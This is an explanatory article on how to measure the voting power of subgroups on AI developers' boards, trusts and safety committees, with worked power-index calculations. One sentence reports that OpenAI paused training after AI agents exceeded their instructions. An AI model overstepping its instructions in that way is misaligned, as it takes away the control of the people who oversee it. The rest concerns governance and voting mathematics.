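# The power of subgroups within AI developers' governance bodies, and how to measure it

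## Who decides at an AI developer, and what it means for a subgroup to have power

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), leave their largest decisions to small boards, committees, trusts and panels. These governance bodies choose who runs the company, and some of them can hold back a new model. If three directors on a board of nine always vote together, their share of the power may differ from their one-third share of the seats.

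Three directors who always vote together on a nine-member board may have much more power than their share of the seats suggests, or none. If a proposal needs five votes, the three need only two of the other six directors to pass it, while the others need five of their six to pass anything the three oppose. If a proposal needs seven votes, the three can block it, because the other six are one vote short. But if it needs five votes and five of the other directors also always vote together, the three never affect the outcome, which makes them powerless voters ("dummies" in the technical literature). The three directors' power therefore depends on how many votes a proposal needs and how the other directors group themselves, neither of which appears in a list of the board's members.

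In 2026, disputes over releasing models made the question of who decides at an AI developer a practical one. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that on September 28 OpenAI announced it was delaying a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its own researchers had voiced. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises an Axios report of November 24, employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to go on training new ones. Some thought the problem fixable, others wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profits first. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which body decides, who sits on it and who put them there, because a count of the employees on each side would not predict it.

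### Bodies that bind the company and bodies that advise it

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest transactions, and its decisions bind everyone below it. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' interests. Two conscientious directors can weigh these differently and so vote in opposite ways on the same release.

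The full board does not vote on every model, so a subgroup that controls the board controls most releases indirectly, by choosing the chief executive and by being able to overrule the chief executive's decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision to release, and the board may reverse it. (OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise these rules.) Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires board approval in a special case. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose, the board and the trust above it must approve the company's written risk assessment. Williams and Freund also suggest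 that Anthropic could promise board approval for all models above a certain capability, which implies that the policy does not already require it.

A board committee is a group of directors that handles one subject for the board, such as pay, accounts or safety. Whether its votes bind the company depends on the authority the board has given it, which can change while the committee's name stays the same. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By November 2025 the committee had the authority to halt a release, according to *Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent's profile of its chair.

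Some boards sit under a controlling trust or foundation, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission and does so mainly by choosing directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of that company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Neither body's power over directors gives it direct control of a model. Anthropic's trust cannot even dismiss the chief executive itself and has to work through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* That takes time, and the directors may disagree with the trustees.

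Internal safety groups are made up of employees. One of them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results for each model covered by the Preparedness Framework, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends release, more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership can decide without the group's opinion, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who makes the group's final decision when one is needed. Even a solid majority of members therefore cannot be sure of determining the group's recommendation, let alone the company's decision. A subgroup has no formal voting power here, though leadership may still take its views into account.

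Outside auditors have the least direct role in decisions. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI said only that it "may" seek the views of external experts. Later that year it signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can be given access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each works on its own assignment, so there is no common vote in which some of them could outnumber the rest. At Anthropic, a third party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, as Williams and Freund note. Such auditors can embarrass a company by what they publish, but their findings bind it only if a contract, a law or the company's own rules attach a consequence to them.

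### Where subgroups come from

A subgroup is some of a body's members who share an employer, a team, a funder or an aim, whether or not they vote together. The definition doesn't require them to vote together because a common interest is much easier to establish than a common vote. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who heads the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who heads the financial company BNY, were joining its board and the operating company's board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. That is enough to make them a subgroup, although there is no public evidence that they have ever voted together.

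Founders start with the first board seats and most of the shares. They can sell much of the company and still keep control by giving themselves shares with extra votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At SpaceX, which also develops AI, Elon Musk alone has control. This difference matters when measuring a subgroup's power, because a group of co-founders can disagree about how to use its votes.

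Executives often sit on the board they answer to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a director of the foundation that controls the company. Executives also influence bodies they do not sit on by choosing the members. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. People who select a body's members will probably choose those whose judgement they trust, which leads to some agreement without any pressure. However, selecting members does not give executives control over their votes, and the Anthropic trustees were chosen for expertise in safety, national security and social enterprise.

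The staff of a single team rarely have seats on governance bodies. They influence decisions through advisory groups, through the test results and risk assessments that others use when they vote, and through the threat of leaving. Anthropic's share structure gives employees a vote, but only on limited matters.

Investors normally gain a say in who sits on a company's board, either by voting their shares or by negotiating for a seat as a condition of investing. AI developers have weakened this link between investment and board seats. When OpenAI finished reorganising in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the operating company and the foundation 26%, but the foundation alone appoints the directors. Measuring power by shareholdings would therefore wrongly rank Microsoft above the foundation.

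At OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors also serve on the operating company's board, so they supervise in one role decisions they made in the other. An exception is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation named to its board and who may attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

### Votes in a committee of five

Suppose five members, A, B, C, D and E, vote on whether to release a model, and a release needs three yes votes. This threshold is called the quota. If A, B and C vote yes and D and E vote no, the release passes. A is decisive because the release would have failed if A alone had switched to no, and B and C are decisive for the same reason. D and E are not decisive, since a fourth yes vote from either of them would not have changed the result.

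If D votes yes as well, the result is four to one and no single member is decisive any longer. But if A and B belong to the same research team and always cast the same vote, they form a bloc, and the bloc is decisive because the release would have only two votes without it. Voting together gives A and B an effect on this result that neither has alone, but whenever they disagree in private, one of them has to vote against his or her own judgement.

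Real subgroups are rarely so disciplined. Their cohesion, meaning how reliably the members vote the same way, can range from independent voting to a full bloc. A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence of cohesion than it looks. If A and B each decided by tossing a coin, they would still agree in half of all votes. They would also agree on a model that all five members consider safe, whatever their ties, so contested votes are better evidence of cohesion.

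If the quota rises to four, C, D and E can no longer release a model by themselves. A and B together then have a veto, meaning that they can stop any release but can't approve one without two more votes. Under a unanimity rule, each of the five would have a veto. Majority rule can have the same effect in a small committee. KSL reported that Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee of two members when the company filed for its stock market listing in October 2026. If such a committee decides by majority, either member can block the other.

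The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the vote fails. In the committee above, a failed vote leaves the model unreleased, so A and B can block the release. Suppose instead that the release goes ahead unless four members vote to halt it. The quota is the same, but A and B can now block the halt. Directors who object to a release under OpenAI's 2025 framework are in this second situation, because they have to reverse a decision that leadership has already made. Working out a subgroup's power in a real committee therefore requires knowing the wording of the motion as well as the membership and quota.

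### Formal power, cohesion and influence

Whether a subgroup has power involves several questions that call for different evidence. One is what the rules would let its members do if they were united. Answering it requires knowing the voting rules and the distribution of seats or shares, but not what anybody wants, which is why theorists speak of a priori voting power. Company charters and stock market filings supply much of this information. For example, Anthropic's founders would win any shareholder vote in which their shares count and a simple majority is enough, if they all voted the same way.

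Whether the seven founders do agree is a question of cohesion, which a charter can't settle. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes them as a core bloc that has stayed united five years after founding the company. All seven are still at the company, which is some evidence of cohesion. It is weaker evidence than a record of how they voted on matters that divided them, because people can remain colleagues for years while regularly outvoting one another.

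A subgroup's influence is what it has in fact changed, and it can have influence without a vote. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had no formal vote on its release under the 2025 framework, but OpenAI held the model back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear how much the researchers contributed to the delay, because leadership might have reached the same decision without them. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown.

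Formal power can also fail to produce a lasting result. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from investors and staff brought him back five days later. Being on the winning side is weak evidence of power too. A committee member who joins every majority is always successful, meaning that the outcome matches their vote, but may never have been decisive.

Seeing the votes would help separate success from influence, but these bodies mostly vote in private, and outsiders learn at most the outcome. In November 2025 Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He later testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain. The dates and reasons are still not public.

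## How to calculate the voting power of a bloc

Even when a board votes in private, outsiders can often find out how many directors it has and how many votes a proposal needs. With those two numbers and an assumption about how the other directors vote, they can calculate a bloc's a priori voting power. The two most widely used measures differ mainly in that assumption.

### Yes-or-no voting games

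Theorists treat a voting rule as a game in which every voter votes yes or no on a proposal, which then passes or fails. *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions* (Kirsch and Langner, 2018) defines such a game by listing the voters and the groups of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. Such a group is called a winning coalition, even if its members haven't agreed on anything. All the voters together must form a winning coalition, an empty group must not, and a winning coalition must remain one when another voter joins it.

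If every director has one vote, a group wins when it has at least as many members as the quota. In a weighted game, voters hold different numbers of votes, and a group wins when its votes add up to at least the quota. A bloc turns a game with one vote per director into a weighted game. For example, three directors who always vote together on a board of nine act as one voter with three votes, alongside six voters with one vote each. This reduces the number of possible patterns of yes and no votes from 512 to 128.

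### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure

In 1946, the British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published a measure of voting power based on how often one voter would determine the result if all voters decided independently and were equally likely to vote yes or no. Other researchers overlooked his paper for decades (Felsenthal and Machover, *Voting Power Measurement*, 2004). John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reached essentially the same measure in the 1960s while criticising proposals to give legislators different numbers of votes. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome by switching sides. Dividing that count by the number of ways the other voters can vote gives the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which is the probability that a voter is decisive.

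On a board of nine with a quota of five, a single director is decisive when exactly four of the other eight vote yes. The other eight can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these contain exactly four yes votes, so the director's power is 70/256, or 0.273.

A bloc is decisive over a wider range of results. Suppose that b of the n members form a bloc and that the quota is q. If fewer than q − b of the other members vote yes, the proposal fails even with the bloc's support. If q or more of them vote yes, it passes without the bloc. The bloc is therefore decisive when the number of yes votes among the other n − b members lies between q − b and q − 1. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k members out of m, its power is:

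[C(n − b, q − b) + … + C(n − b, q − 1)] / 2^(n − b)

For a bloc of three on the nine-member board, the range runs from two to four yes votes among the other six directors. There are 15 ways to get two yes votes, 20 ways to get three and 15 ways to get four, which makes 50 out of 64, or 0.781. The same calculation for other sizes gives these results:

| Members in the bloc | Share of seats | Yes votes among the others that make the bloc decisive | Power of the bloc | Power of each other member |
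|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 4 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 22% | 3 or 4 | 0.547 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 33% | 2 to 4 | 0.781 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 44% | 1 to 4 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 56% | 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 |

A bloc with three of the nine seats is decisive in more than three-quarters of cases, provided that the other six members vote independently. A fourth member brings the bloc close to full control, and a fifth leaves the other members with no voting power.

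Each new member adds less power to the bloc than the one before. The second adds 0.273, the third 0.234, the fourth 0.156 and the fifth 0.063. These are the figures in the last column, because a bloc that absorbs another voter gains exactly the power that voter had outside it. As the bloc grows, each director still outside it has less power.

Power also determines how often a voter gets its way. Under Penrose's assumption, the probability that the outcome matches a voter's vote is one half plus half of the voter's power. A voter with no power therefore gets its way in 50% of votes, a director on an unorganised board in 64%, and the bloc of three in 89%.

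### What each member of the bloc gains

The bloc's power belongs to whoever decides how it votes. If one director leads and the other two follow, the leader has all of the bloc's 0.781 voting power. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) analyzes the case in which the members decide their position by an internal majority vote and then all vote that way on the board.

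On the nine-member board, a member of a three-person bloc is decisive within the bloc when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The bloc is decisive on the board with probability 50/64. Multiplying the two gives the member a 0.391 probability of being decisive on the board, compared with 0.273 if nobody had formed a bloc. Because the bloc's three votes always move together, an outsider is decisive only if the bloc votes yes and exactly one of the other five outsiders does too, or if the bloc votes no and exactly four of them vote yes. The probability is 5/32, or 0.156, whichever way the bloc votes. Although everyone still has one vote, each bloc member's voting power has risen by 43% and each outsider's has fallen by 43%.

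Two directors who form a bloc in this way gain nothing individually. When they disagree, neither has a majority, so in Gelman's model a coin toss decides the bloc's vote. Each director therefore has half of the bloc's power of 0.547, which is 0.273, the same as before. Five directors who form a bloc control the board completely, but each has a power of only 0.375, slightly less than in a bloc of three, because each has more colleagues to persuade. According to Gelman, members of large bodies do best in a bloc of about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters.

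If the other six directors respond by forming two blocs of three, every director's voting power becomes 0.25. That is more than the 0.156 the six had after the first bloc formed, but less than the 0.273 all nine had at the start. Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. He suggests that blocs should tend to form and dissolve as members seek more voting power. Blocs on a company board may last longer than this model implies, because a shared employer or a long friendship can hold directors together when voting power alone would not.

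### The Shapley-Shubik index

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, used game theory to derive a different measure. In their model, voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, and the voter who brings the total up to the quota is pivotal. As Riker (1964) puts it in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, a voter's index is the number of orders in which that voter is pivotal, divided by the number of possible orders.

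With the bloc of three on the nine-member board, the voters to put in order are the bloc and six individuals. The bloc is equally likely to be in any of the seven positions. If nobody or one person has joined before it, its three votes bring the total to at most four, which is too few. If two, three or four people have joined, its votes bring the total to at least five and the proposal passes. If five or six have joined, the proposal has already passed. The bloc is therefore pivotal in three of the seven positions, so its index is 3/7, or 0.429. The six individuals share the remaining 4/7 equally, which gives each of them 0.095.

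This 0.429 is consistent with the earlier 0.781 because the two figures measure different things. Shapley-Shubik figures are shares that add up to 1, whereas Penrose-Banzhaf figures are probabilities and can add up to more or less than 1. Dividing the bloc's Penrose-Banzhaf figure by the sum of all the voters' figures gives the bloc a share of 5/11, or 0.455, which is close to its Shapley-Shubik share of 3/7, or 0.429. Both shares are well above the bloc's one-third of the seats.

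The random order is an unrealistic model of how a board decides, and Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device". The mathematician Philip Straffin later found a behavioural assumption that leads to the same index. Suppose that each proposal has a level of appeal, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that each voter independently supports the proposal with that probability. The number of yes votes among the six other directors is then equally likely to be anything from zero to six. The bloc is decisive for three of these seven numbers, so its index is again 3/7.

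Kirsch and Langner recommend the Penrose-Banzhaf measure when the other members decide independently, in which case close votes are common and a bloc of three is often decisive. They recommend the Shapley-Shubik index when a common opinion sways all the other members, in which case lopsided votes are just as likely as close ones and the bloc is decisive less often. Directors deciding on a release have usually seen the same test results, so the Penrose-Banzhaf figure of 0.781 probably overstates how often a bloc of three would change the outcome.

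Researchers also disagree about what power is. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as influence over an outcome from power as a share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. They hold that Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence, while Shapley and Shubik's original reasoning concerned shares of a prize. Team leaders who vote on how to split a fixed supply of compute are dividing a prize. Releasing a model, by contrast, affects every director regardless of how they voted, so the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the more natural choice for that decision.

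Dividing a prize also requires members to make bargains and check that others keep them. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is impossible when ballots are secret even from colleagues. Votes on AI developers' boards are private, but directors can often see how their colleagues voted.

### Blocking a proposal and passing one

When the quota is a simple majority, a bloc is as good at passing proposals as at stopping them. A higher quota makes passing them harder and stopping them easier. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure for each ability in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, published 1971). The power to prevent action is the probability that a voter is decisive, given that the proposal passes. The power to initiate action is the corresponding probability, given that the proposal fails.

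If the quota on the nine-member board is raised to six, a proposal that the bloc of three supports needs at least three of the six other directors to pass. This happens in 42 of the 64 ways those directors can vote. A proposal that the bloc opposes passes only if all six others support it, which can happen in one way. Of the 128 possible voting patterns, the proposal therefore passes in 43 and fails in 85. The bloc is decisive when three, four or five of the others vote yes, which can happen in 41 ways. It could have stopped 41 of the 43 successful proposals, so its power to prevent action is 41/43, or 0.953. It could have rescued 41 of the 85 failed proposals, so its power to initiate action is 41/85, or 0.482.

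Leech (2002) argues in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* that theorists wrongly dismissed these measures as restatements of Banzhaf's. The table below gives all of them for the bloc of three, along with the board's power to act, which is the share of voting patterns in which a proposal passes.

| Quota | Board's power to act | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
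|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.500 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.336 | 0.641 | 0.953 | 0.482 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.172 | 0.344 | 1 | 0.208 |

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of the bloc's power falls as the quota rises. This reflects the bloc's declining ability to pass proposals but does not capture its growing ability to block them. At a quota of seven, the bloc has a veto.

This gap matters when a board decides whether to release a model or stop it. Suppose that any motion needs six votes, the three directors in the bloc think a model unsafe, and the other six vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no. A motion to release the model passes despite the bloc's opposition only if all six others support it, which has a probability of 1/64, or less than 2%. If the release will instead go ahead unless the board votes to halt it, the bloc needs three allies among the other six,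 and it fails to find them in 22 of the 64 possible voting patterns, or 34%. A release the bloc opposes is therefore more than twenty times as likely when the motion is to halt rather than to release. With a quota of five, the probability would be 11% either way.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, directors who object to a release need a vote to halt it. If that vote requires more than a simple majority, they are in a weaker position than directors who support the release. The opposite arrangement would let any single director halt a release, just as any member of a group can raise a fire alarm, one of Coleman's examples. Each director would then have complete power to initiate a halt and almost none to prevent one.

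A high quota can make it harder for the members who demand it to pass their own proposals. When Britain and the United States negotiated the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1943, the Americans held about 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to require 80%, which would give them a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. Leech calculated that under the Fund's later 85% quota, the United States has complete power to prevent action, but its power to initiate action is close to zero, as are all the other measures for the five largest members. Similarly, a cautious minority on a company's board might welcome a high quota for releases but regret it if the same quota applied to dismissing the chief executive.

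### Abstentions, casting votes and a third option

The effect of an abstention depends on how the rules define the quota. Suppose the bloc of three abstains, while four of the other six directors support a proposal and two oppose it. If the proposal needs five votes out of nine, it fails, and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If it needs a majority of the votes cast, it passes by four to two, although the bloc could have defeated it by voting no. The same question arises when directors stand aside because of a conflict of interest.

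Theorists neglected abstention for a long time. In the United Nations Security Council, a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it but not by abstaining. Felsenthal and Machover found that almost all of the literature on voting power had wrongly described the rule as requiring every permanent member to vote yes. They and others have since extended the measures of voting power to voting rules that treat abstention as a separate choice.

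A chair's casting vote matters when a tie is possible. Suppose eight directors vote and the chair may vote a second time to break a four-to-four tie. If the chair always votes the same way twice, the chair in effect has two of nine votes, with a quota of five. The chair's power is then 0.547, the same as that of a bloc of two on the nine-member board, and each other director's is 0.234. If ties simply defeated the proposal, all eight would have 0.273. The casting vote therefore doubles the chair's power, and a bloc of three that includes the chair is as strong as a bloc of four on the nine-member board. But a chair who votes only to break a tie among the other eight members of a nine-member board has no advantage, because the results are the same as in a majority vote among all nine.

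A board may also choose among three options, such as releasing a model, restricting it to selected users or delaying it. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021), in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power*, use an extension of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for such choices. They assume each voter is equally likely to have any ranking of the options. They then count how often a change in one voter's ranking would change the winner, and divide by the count for a dictator whose first choice always wins.

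In one of their examples, four groups with 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes choose among three candidates. In a yes-or-no vote with a quota of seven, any two of the three larger groups can pass a proposal, and the smallest group is powerless. When each group votes for its favourite candidate and the one with the most votes wins (plurality rule), the smallest group has about 7% of a dictator's influence, because the larger groups may each vote for a different candidate. The larger groups have 63%, 48% and 44%. Under plurality rule, with ties going to whichever option comes first on a fixed list, a bloc of three on the nine-member board would have 83% of a dictator's influence, compared with 78% in a yes-or-no vote.

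With three options, the method of voting can matter more than the number of seats. Suppose four of nine directors prefer release to restriction and restriction to delay. A bloc of three prefers delay, then restriction, then release, and the last two directors prefer restriction, then delay, then release. If each director votes for a first choice and the option with the most votes wins, release wins with four votes, although five directors consider it the worst option. The bloc could prevent this by voting for restriction, which would then win by five votes to four. If the board instead began with a yes-or-no vote on release, the motion would fail and the bloc could still vote for delay afterwards. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore have considerable power without extra votes.

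### Why a share of the seats misleads

The clearest cases come from bodies whose members hold different numbers of votes. When the European Economic Community began, its Council needed 12 votes to pass a proposal. The article *Voting power* explains that Luxembourg's one vote could never make a difference, because every other country had an even number of votes and their votes could never add up to exactly 11. If another country with one vote had joined, Luxembourg's share of the votes would have fallen but its power would have risen, because the two countries together could have changed a result.

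Unequal votes can also give equal power. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2018) studies a game in which four players have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is six. Listing all 16 combinations of yes and no votes shows that the first player can change the outcome in 10 of them, the second and third in 6 each despite their unequal votes, and the fourth in 2.

In another paradox, a bloc can have less power than the sum of its members' separate powers, which seems to suggest that forming one is a mistake. Three directors voting separately on the nine-member board have a power of 0.273 each, or 0.820 in total, but as a bloc they have only 0.781. In 1999, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis used a similar example to argue against power indices. Calculations for the European Union's Council of Ministers had shown that four Mediterranean governments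 would have a smaller share of total power as a bloc than separately, and Garrett and Tsebelis asked why any government would join such a bloc.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000) replied in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that adding the separate figures makes no sense. Each is the probability of an event, and several directors can be decisive in the same vote, so the sum counts some votes more than once. With four directors on the nine-member board, the sum would be 1.09, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They also pointed out that the critics had used shares of total power. The Mediterranean bloc's probability of being decisive would have been 0.355, slightly more than the 0.325 obtained by adding the separate probabilities.

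A voter's share of power can even fall when its power increases. Felsenthal and Machover describe a game with a quota of 11, in which one voter has 6 votes, another has 5 and five more have 1 each. If the largest voter takes over the vote of one of the smallest, its probability of being decisive rises from 0.516 to 0.531, but its share of the total power falls from 47.8% to 47.2% because some of the other voters become more powerful too. Probabilities are therefore a safer guide than shares to whether a subgroup has gained or lost power from a change in a board's rules.

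A bloc's share of the votes is sometimes a reasonable guide to its power. Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that large states voting as blocs would have more than their fair share of power in the House of Representatives. Votes and power can differ, as he thought, but Felsenthal and Machover calculated that in this case power would have been almost exactly proportional to votes. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2004) discusses conditions under which the two tend to converge in very large bodies. AI developers' boards and committees are much too small for analysts to rely on this.

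### Can rules alone reveal who has power?

Garrett and Tsebelis objected, more fundamentally, that the indices ignore what voters want. If five of the six directors outside the bloc are certain to support a release, the release already has the five votes it needs. The bloc then has no power in that vote, even though its a priori power is 0.781.

Felsenthal and Machover agree that the measures leave out preferences, and argue that they are meant to. Someone who designs a constitution should not fit it to the current members' opinions and alliances, because these change while the rules remain. They note that in the European Union, Britain and Spain might disagree strongly about fishing but mostly agree on another issue. They also argue that a priori power, which comes from the rules alone, provides a benchmark even for those who study real decisions. A voter's actual power combines its a priori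 power with the effect of the current pattern of opinions, and nobody can separate the two without first calculating a priori power.

They therefore prefer to add information about preferences to the existing models rather than start again. The economist Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues tried this by placing each voter's preferred outcome in a space and measuring how much closer the voter gets to it, on average, than a powerless voter would. Felsenthal and Machover proved that when this space is perfectly symmetrical and favours no outcome, this measure equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant.

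Their defence is convincing for questions about rules, such as whether a charter would let three directors block a release after half the board has changed. It is weaker for forecasting a particular vote. The governments in the Council of Ministers change, but a company's founders may pick directors because their views are known and unlikely to change. Penrose thought that even then voting is "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter", because a representative's future decisions are hard to predict. Coleman claimed more modestly that an analysis of the rules cannot predict behaviour by itself but is a useful input to predictions. When directors' opinions are well known, a forecast should rely more on those opinions than on the assumption that each director is equally likely to vote either way.

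## How unity within a subgroup changes its power

A bloc of three on a nine-member board has a power of 0.781 only if its members always vote together. Three researchers from one safety team, or three directors nominated by one investor, may usually want the same outcome but sometimes split their votes. Their power then depends on how reliably they vote together.

### Teams whose members sometimes break ranks

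A team's line is the position it favours on a proposal. Gelman defines a single voter's power as the probability that a proposal passes if they vote yes, minus the probability that it passes if they vote no. A line's power can be defined in the same way, as the probability that a proposal passes when the team favours it, minus the probability that it passes when the team opposes it. If the team is fully united and the other members vote independently, the line's power equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

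Suppose that three of nine directors form a team, the quota is five, and each team member follows the team's line half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. A coin toss matches the line half the time, so each member votes for it with probability 0.75. When the team favours a proposal, the chances that three, two, one or none of its members vote yes are 27/64, 27/64, 9/64 and 1/64. The proposal then needs at least two, three, four or five yes votes from the six other directors. If they all vote by coin toss, the chances of that are 57/64, 42/64, 22/64 and 7/64. Multiplying each pair of chances and adding the results gives a probability of 0.703 that the proposal passes. When the team opposes the proposal, the same steps give 0.297. The power of the line is the difference, 0.405, which is about half of what a united team would have.

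More generally, if each member follows the line with probability r and otherwise votes by coin toss, the line's power on this board is 0.820r − 0.039r³. The 0.820 is three times the power of a director who votes alone, and the second term subtracts a little for votes in which the team has more support than it needs. Power therefore grows almost in proportion to r, with no threshold at which it suddenly jumps.

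| How often members follow the line (r) | Chance that a member votes for the line | Chance that two members agree | Power of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 53% | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 88% | 78% | 0.599 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 0.710 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.781 |

Two members of the half-loyal team agree in 63% of votes, not far above the 50% expected of two people who vote by coin toss. An observer could easily overlook such a team, although it has half the power of a full bloc.

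A team needs more discipline to use a veto. If the quota is seven and all six other directors support a proposal, the team can block it only if all three members vote no. If each member follows the team's line 75% of the time, the team blocks the proposal in 42% of cases. Even if each is 95% reliable, the team fails to block about one such proposal in seven. A charter may give three seats enough votes for a veto, but a founder or investor who relies on it has to be very sure that all three people will vote together.

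### Unpredictable teams and votes in play

Zwillinger extends the Banzhaf measure to teams differently. In his model, a team's leader has some probability of supporting a proposal, and each member independently follows the leader with another probability. These give the probability of each possible number of yes votes from the team. For each number of yes votes the other players might cast, Zwillinger calculates the probability that the team brings the total up to the quota and the probability that it falls short. He takes the smaller of the two as the share of the team's votes that is "in play". The team's influence is the average of this share over the other players' possible votes, and its share of power is its influence divided by the sum of all players' influence.

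The effect is easiest to see with a single player. In Zwillinger's game with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of six, the largest player has 5/12 of the power when it is equally likely to vote either way. If it is certain to vote yes, its share falls to zero. The proposal then needs two more votes, which either the second or the third player can supply alone, so each of them has half the power and the smallest player has none.

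By Zwillinger's measure, a team whose leader has a fixed position is most powerful when its members ignore the leader and vote at random, but the power of the line would then be zero. Someone lobbying a board would want Zwillinger's measure, because it shows whose votes are still worth bargaining for. The power of the line shows how much a team's wishes affect the result, so it would suit someone worried that the team controls the board.

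Zwillinger applies his method to the United States Senate of 2013, where ending a debate sometimes took 60 votes. His model has 53 Democrats, 45 Republicans and two independents. When the Democratic leader wants to end the debate and the Republican leader does not, each party has 0.35 of the power and the two independents together have 0.30. This surprising result depends on an error. Zwillinger cites figures showing that Democrats voted with their party 94% of the time and Republicans 84%, but he swaps them in his model. With the swapped figures, the motion would get about 48 votes on average, so the index divides up a tiny chance of success. With the correct figures, it would get about 58, and the result would often be in doubt.

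### Groups formed in advance

In 1977 Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley-Shubik index to bodies whose members form groups before voting. In *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025) describe his method as bargaining on two levels. First, the groups divide the power among themselves, each acting as a single player. The members of each group then divide its share according to what some of them could achieve if they left the rest and allied with other groups. They may ally only with whole groups.

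On the nine-member board, a team of three has 3/7 of the power in the first step. Its members are interchangeable, so they share it equally and each receives 1/7, or 0.143, compared with 0.111 if nobody had formed a team.

The second step matters more when members differ. Suppose the chair of an eight-member board has two votes, every other director has one, and the chair forms a group with one colleague. Together they have three of the nine votes and again 3/7 of the power. The group is pivotal when two, three or four of the other directors have already joined in support of a proposal. If two have joined, the proposal needs all three of the group's votes, so whichever member of the pair joins last is pivotal. If four have joined, it needs one more vote, so whichever joins first is pivotal. If three have joined, it needs two more votes, so the chair is pivotal in either order. The chair therefore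 receives 2/7 of the power and the colleague 1/7.

Mascareñas-Pazos and her co-authors apply Owen's two levels to a newer index by Dan Felsenthal. Felsenthal assumed that people building a majority want to share the gains with as few partners as possible. His index therefore counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, treats them as equally likely, and splits the power in each coalition equally among its members. The Felsenthal-Owen index does this first among the groups and then among the members of each group.

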